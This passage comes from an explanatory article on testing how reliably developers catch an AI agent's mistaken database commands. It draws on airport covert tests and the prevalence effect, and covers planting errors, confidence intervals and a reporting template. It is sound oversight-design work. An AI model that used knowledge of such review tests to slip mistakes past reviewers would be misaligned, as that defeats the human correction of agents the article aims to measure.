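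Screeners had done better in the TSA's own covert tests. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat those tests at 40 airports, and GAO reports that screeners did worse against the contractor's testers than they had against local ones. Zenko suggests in *How Not to Red Team* that screeners knew some of the local testers or could tell that they worked for the government. According to Defense Daily, in an earlier round of tests by the inspector general, TSA officials had sent field staff an e-mail describing one of the testers.

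Finding weaknesses did not ensure that anyone fixed them. The TSA neither required airports to follow the recommendations from its own tests nor tracked whether they did. By June 2019, it had completed one of the eight recommendations from 2017, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019). More recently, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that a classified report on another round of covert tests had stalled inside DHS.

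### Why planting errors changes the catch rate

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that the miss rate rose fourfold when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. Baddeley and Colquhoun had found something similar decades earlier, but with signals that quickly disappeared. In screening work the image stays in view until the person moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, and the same is true of an approval prompt.

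According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely see a target want more evidence before reporting one. They also decide faster that nothing is there and look at fewer of the objects in each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. Neither forcing people to answer more slowly nor having two people search together helped. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, led people to find more of the rare ones, and these bursts also raised false alarms.

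*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no sign of the effect, possibly because the task was fairly easy. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. All of these experiments used images, so the effect could be larger or smaller for someone reading an agent's commands.

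If it does apply to commands, planting errors changes the catch rate that the test is meant to measure. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's commands is a mistake. Planting errors in another 2.9%, as the European airport did with bags, would make mistakes 30 times as common. During the test, a developer with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 might catch 84% of mistakes and reject about 2% of acceptable commands. When the planting ends and mistakes are rare again, the developer's threshold for rejecting a command may rise by one standard deviation. The catch rate would then fall to 50% and the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%, even though the developer is just as good at telling mistakes from acceptable commands.

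Frequent planting is therefore good training, but it makes reviewers look better than they would be without it. The higher detection rate may be genuine while the planting continues, because reviewers who can't tell planted errors from natural ones have to look for both. It is misleading if an organisation plants many errors for a month, publishes the rate and then stops planting. A sensible compromise is to train reviewers with bursts of errors in practice sessions and measure them with a low, steady rate of planting in ordinary work.

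### A test for the online shop

Suppose the shop's agent now produces about 2,500 approval prompts a month, and five developers share them. Planting errors in 1% of the prompts gives 25 planted errors a month, or 50 in two months.

1. Collect real mistakes. The shop can take them from incident records, reversed changes and customer complaints, but those contain only mistakes that somebody noticed. Examining a random sample of approved commands should turn up some of the others. The collection needs omissions too, such as deleting an account but leaving its owner on the mailing list. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers, the best of which caught 71. None of the reviewers caught seven of the errors, and in all seven Litvak had removed information instead of inserting a mistake.

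2. Grade each mistake by the harm it would do if nobody corrected it. Someone who knows the business but won't take the test should do this before it starts. The shop should plant severe mistakes more often than they occur naturally, or it will learn almost nothing about them. GAO criticised one TSA office in 2019 for choosing its covert tests largely by professional judgement instead of using the agency's assessment of the likeliest threats.

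3. Plant the mistakes without notice. The developers know that tests happen, but not when. As in Anthropic's trial, the software replaces the command in a real prompt. It also has to change the agent's explanation, or the mismatch will give the test away. A random schedule should cover every developer and include late afternoons and Fridays, and only the tester should have access to it.

4. Block the effects in two separate places. Approving a planted command should run nothing, and the database should also refuse it in case the first block fails. The tester tries both blocks with a harmless command before planting a dangerous one.

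5. Record every catch and miss, the time each decision took, and the reason for every refusal. The tester then examines the refusals of ordinary commands to find the false alarms. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate, partly because many of the refused bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tested an AI checker of published research, also needed two kinds of evidence. The researchers inserted 90 mistakes into papers to find out what share the checker caught, and separately examined its flags on 60 unaltered papers to find out what share were right.

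6. Follow each case through to repair. A developer may refuse a bad deletion and then approve a second version based on the same mistaken rule. In the *EduPanel* study, experts often gave a planted error a low score for agreement but left their own rating unchanged. The tester should therefore wait to see whether the developer corrects the rule before revealing the test. After a miss, the tester can remove some invented accounts and see whether anyone notices and restores them within the seven days that backups last.

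The last step gives the other two quantities in the correction capacity formula: the share of missed mistakes that someone notices in time and the share of those that someone repairs.

### What 40 catches out of 50 can establish

Suppose the developers catch 40 of the 50 planted errors. Their catch rate in the test is 80%, but another 50 errors would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. One common method, the Wilson interval, is

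(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The developers may be missing one mistake in nine or one in three.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula treats all 50 results as independent. Each developer contributed ten of them, and a careless developer will miss several. Lijo simulated a study with 16 workers who differed in how much a tool helped them, and found that intervals ignoring those differences contained the true value 88% of the time instead of 95%. If the correlation between one developer's results is 0.1, the shop's 50 errors carry about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 61% to 91%.

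A perfect score also doesn't show that reviewers catch every error. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of catching 60 errors in a row is (1 − m)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when m is about 4.9%, so reviewers who miss nearly one error in 20 could still catch all 60. Dividing 3 by the number of errors gives a quick approximation of this miss rate, which here is 5%.

The results look much less certain once the shop separates them by harm.

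| Harm if uncorrected | Planted | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor ($10) | 30 | 25 | 66% to 93% |
| Serious ($500) | 15 | 11 | 48% to 89% |
| Severe ($10,000) | 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
| All | 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |

The developers stopped 79% of the planted harm. If they had missed one more severe error, that figure would have fallen to 62%. Both percentages depend on the mix of errors the shop planted. To estimate the share of harm they would stop in ordinary work, the shop would have to weight each row by how often that kind of mistake occurs.

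Planting severe errors is a much better way to expose a weak reviewer than to certify a strong one. Someone who misses half of all severe errors has only a 3% chance of catching five in a row. But to be 95% confident that a reviewer's miss rate is below 1%, the shop would need to see them catch 299 severe errors without a miss, which would take a year at 25 planted errors a month, even if every one were severe. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 errors and ten years. The shop can test a rule, such as the block on deleting more than 500 accounts, with several thousand varied commands in an afternoon, so it should rely on rules of that kind to prevent the mistakes it can't tolerate.

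Measuring an improvement is slow too. If the shop changed its prompts and hoped to raise the catch rate from 80% to 90%, it would need about 200 planted errors before the change and 200 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing two designs may be quicker in a practice session, where errors can be more frequent. A smaller test in real work could then check the better design.

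### Objections to planting errors

Planted errors may be unlike natural ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 composite images from their own airport. They judged that 34% looked artificial or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of fakes projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. Context matters for commands too. A planted deletion will stand out if the agent had just been fixing the payment page. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment caught 89% of the errors that put another company's figure into a brief, where the duplicate figure revealed the error, and between 44% and 67% of the other kinds.

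Reviewers may also learn what the planted errors look like. At the European airport, the catch rate for fake images rose over four years, and Buser and colleagues cannot tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more when the average catch rate approaches 90%, starting with the easiest to catch. The shop has far fewer errors to plant than an airport and can use each one only once. It can also ask developers after each test whether they had suspected a planted error, and report the catch rate with and without those cases.

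Some staff will feel deceived, especially if they first learn of the tests from a bad score. Airport screeners know that the software tests them. The shop should likewise explain the method beforehand, agree on who will see the results, and tell each developer what they missed once the case is over. Announcing the tests may make people more careful, which inflates the result a little, but secret tests could make developers less willing to report their own mistakes. Individual scores would be a poor basis for discipline because each developer faces only ten planted errors in two months. It would take 20 months to reach the 100 that gave even a rough ranking of airport screeners.

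A test can also do damage. The blocks may fail, or a developer who thinks the accounts are gone may write to tell customers so. People may also come to regard every alarm as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only fake threats may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that no fake is present. In the shop, the genuine command behind a planted one could also be wrong, so it needs a fresh review. The tester should be reachable during every test, so that anyone about to act on a planted error can find out in time.

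### Random second review

The shop can avoid deception by having a second person check a random sample of the commands its developers approved. The second reviewer should not know about the first decision, and should work from the database and the original request rather than the agent's summary. This finds natural mistakes, including kinds nobody thought to plant.

Suppose the developers see 5,000 ordinary prompts during the two months and refuse 90, of which 30 are real mistakes. The second reviewer examines 500 of the 4,910 approved commands and finds two mistakes, which suggests about 20 among all the approved commands. If the second reviewer catches only 80% of mistakes, the better estimate is about 25. By that estimate, the developers caught about 30 of 55 natural mistakes, or 55%, compared with 80% of the planted ones.

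The gap could mean that the planted errors were too easy, but two mistakes in 500 is weak evidence. The interval for the developers' catch rate on natural mistakes runs from about 25% to 82%. Random review is least informative when mistakes are rarest, which is when planting helps most. Random review works better if the shop samples dangerous commands more heavily and adjusts for this in the calculation.

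A second review can also correct mistakes if it happens before the backups expire. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra targets was no better for detection than having two people screen each image. However, both reviewers are still subject to the prevalence effect, and two developers may find the same mistake reasonable.

### A template for reporting correction capacity

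A report should give counts as well as percentages so that someone outside the team can recalculate the result. The denominator must include every planted error, even if the reviewer left before responding to it. Missing records can hide failures. In 2013, nearly 14% of US airports submitted no data from threat image projection, although GAO now lists its recommendation to collect complete data as implemented.

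The comparison without review keeps the developers from getting credit for mistakes that automated checks would have stopped anyway. Before the shop plants the first error, it should write down what would count as failure and what it would do in response. Otherwise it will be tempted to decide afterwards that 80% was good enough. The right-hand column gives the invented results for the shop.

| Item | What to report | The shop's result |
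|---|---|---|
| Scope | The agent, the actions and reviewers tested, the dates, and the planting rate | Database commands, five developers, two months, 1% of prompts |
| Denominator | All planted errors, all ordinary prompts, and the actions that ran without a prompt | 50 planted errors and 5,000 prompts; another 11,000 commands ran without a prompt, and the test does not cover them |
| Harm weights | The loss assigned to each grade, and who assigned it | $10, $500 and $10,000, set by the head of customer service before the test |
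| Stopped in advance | Catches by count and by harm | 40 of 50; 79% of the harm |
| Repaired afterwards | Missed errors that someone noticed and repaired in time | 3 of 10, one minor and two serious |
| Correction capacity | Errors stopped or repaired, by count and by harm | 86% by count; 81% by harm |
| Comparison without review | What automated checks alone do with the same errors | They stopped 22, all of which the developers also caught, so review in advance added 18 |
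| Cost | False alarms and delay | 60 false alarms, or about 1.2% of acceptable commands; median decision time 9 seconds |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for the total and for severe errors | 74% to 93% for capacity by count, or wider if developers differ; 38% to 96% for catching severe errors |
| Check against natural mistakes | The catch rate estimated from random second review | About 55%, with a range of 25% to 82% |
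| Result that counts as failure | A limit set before the test, and what happens if the result crosses it | Any severe error that nobody stops or repairs. One got through, so the agent loses permission to delete accounts until the shop has added a one-week delay and repeated the test |
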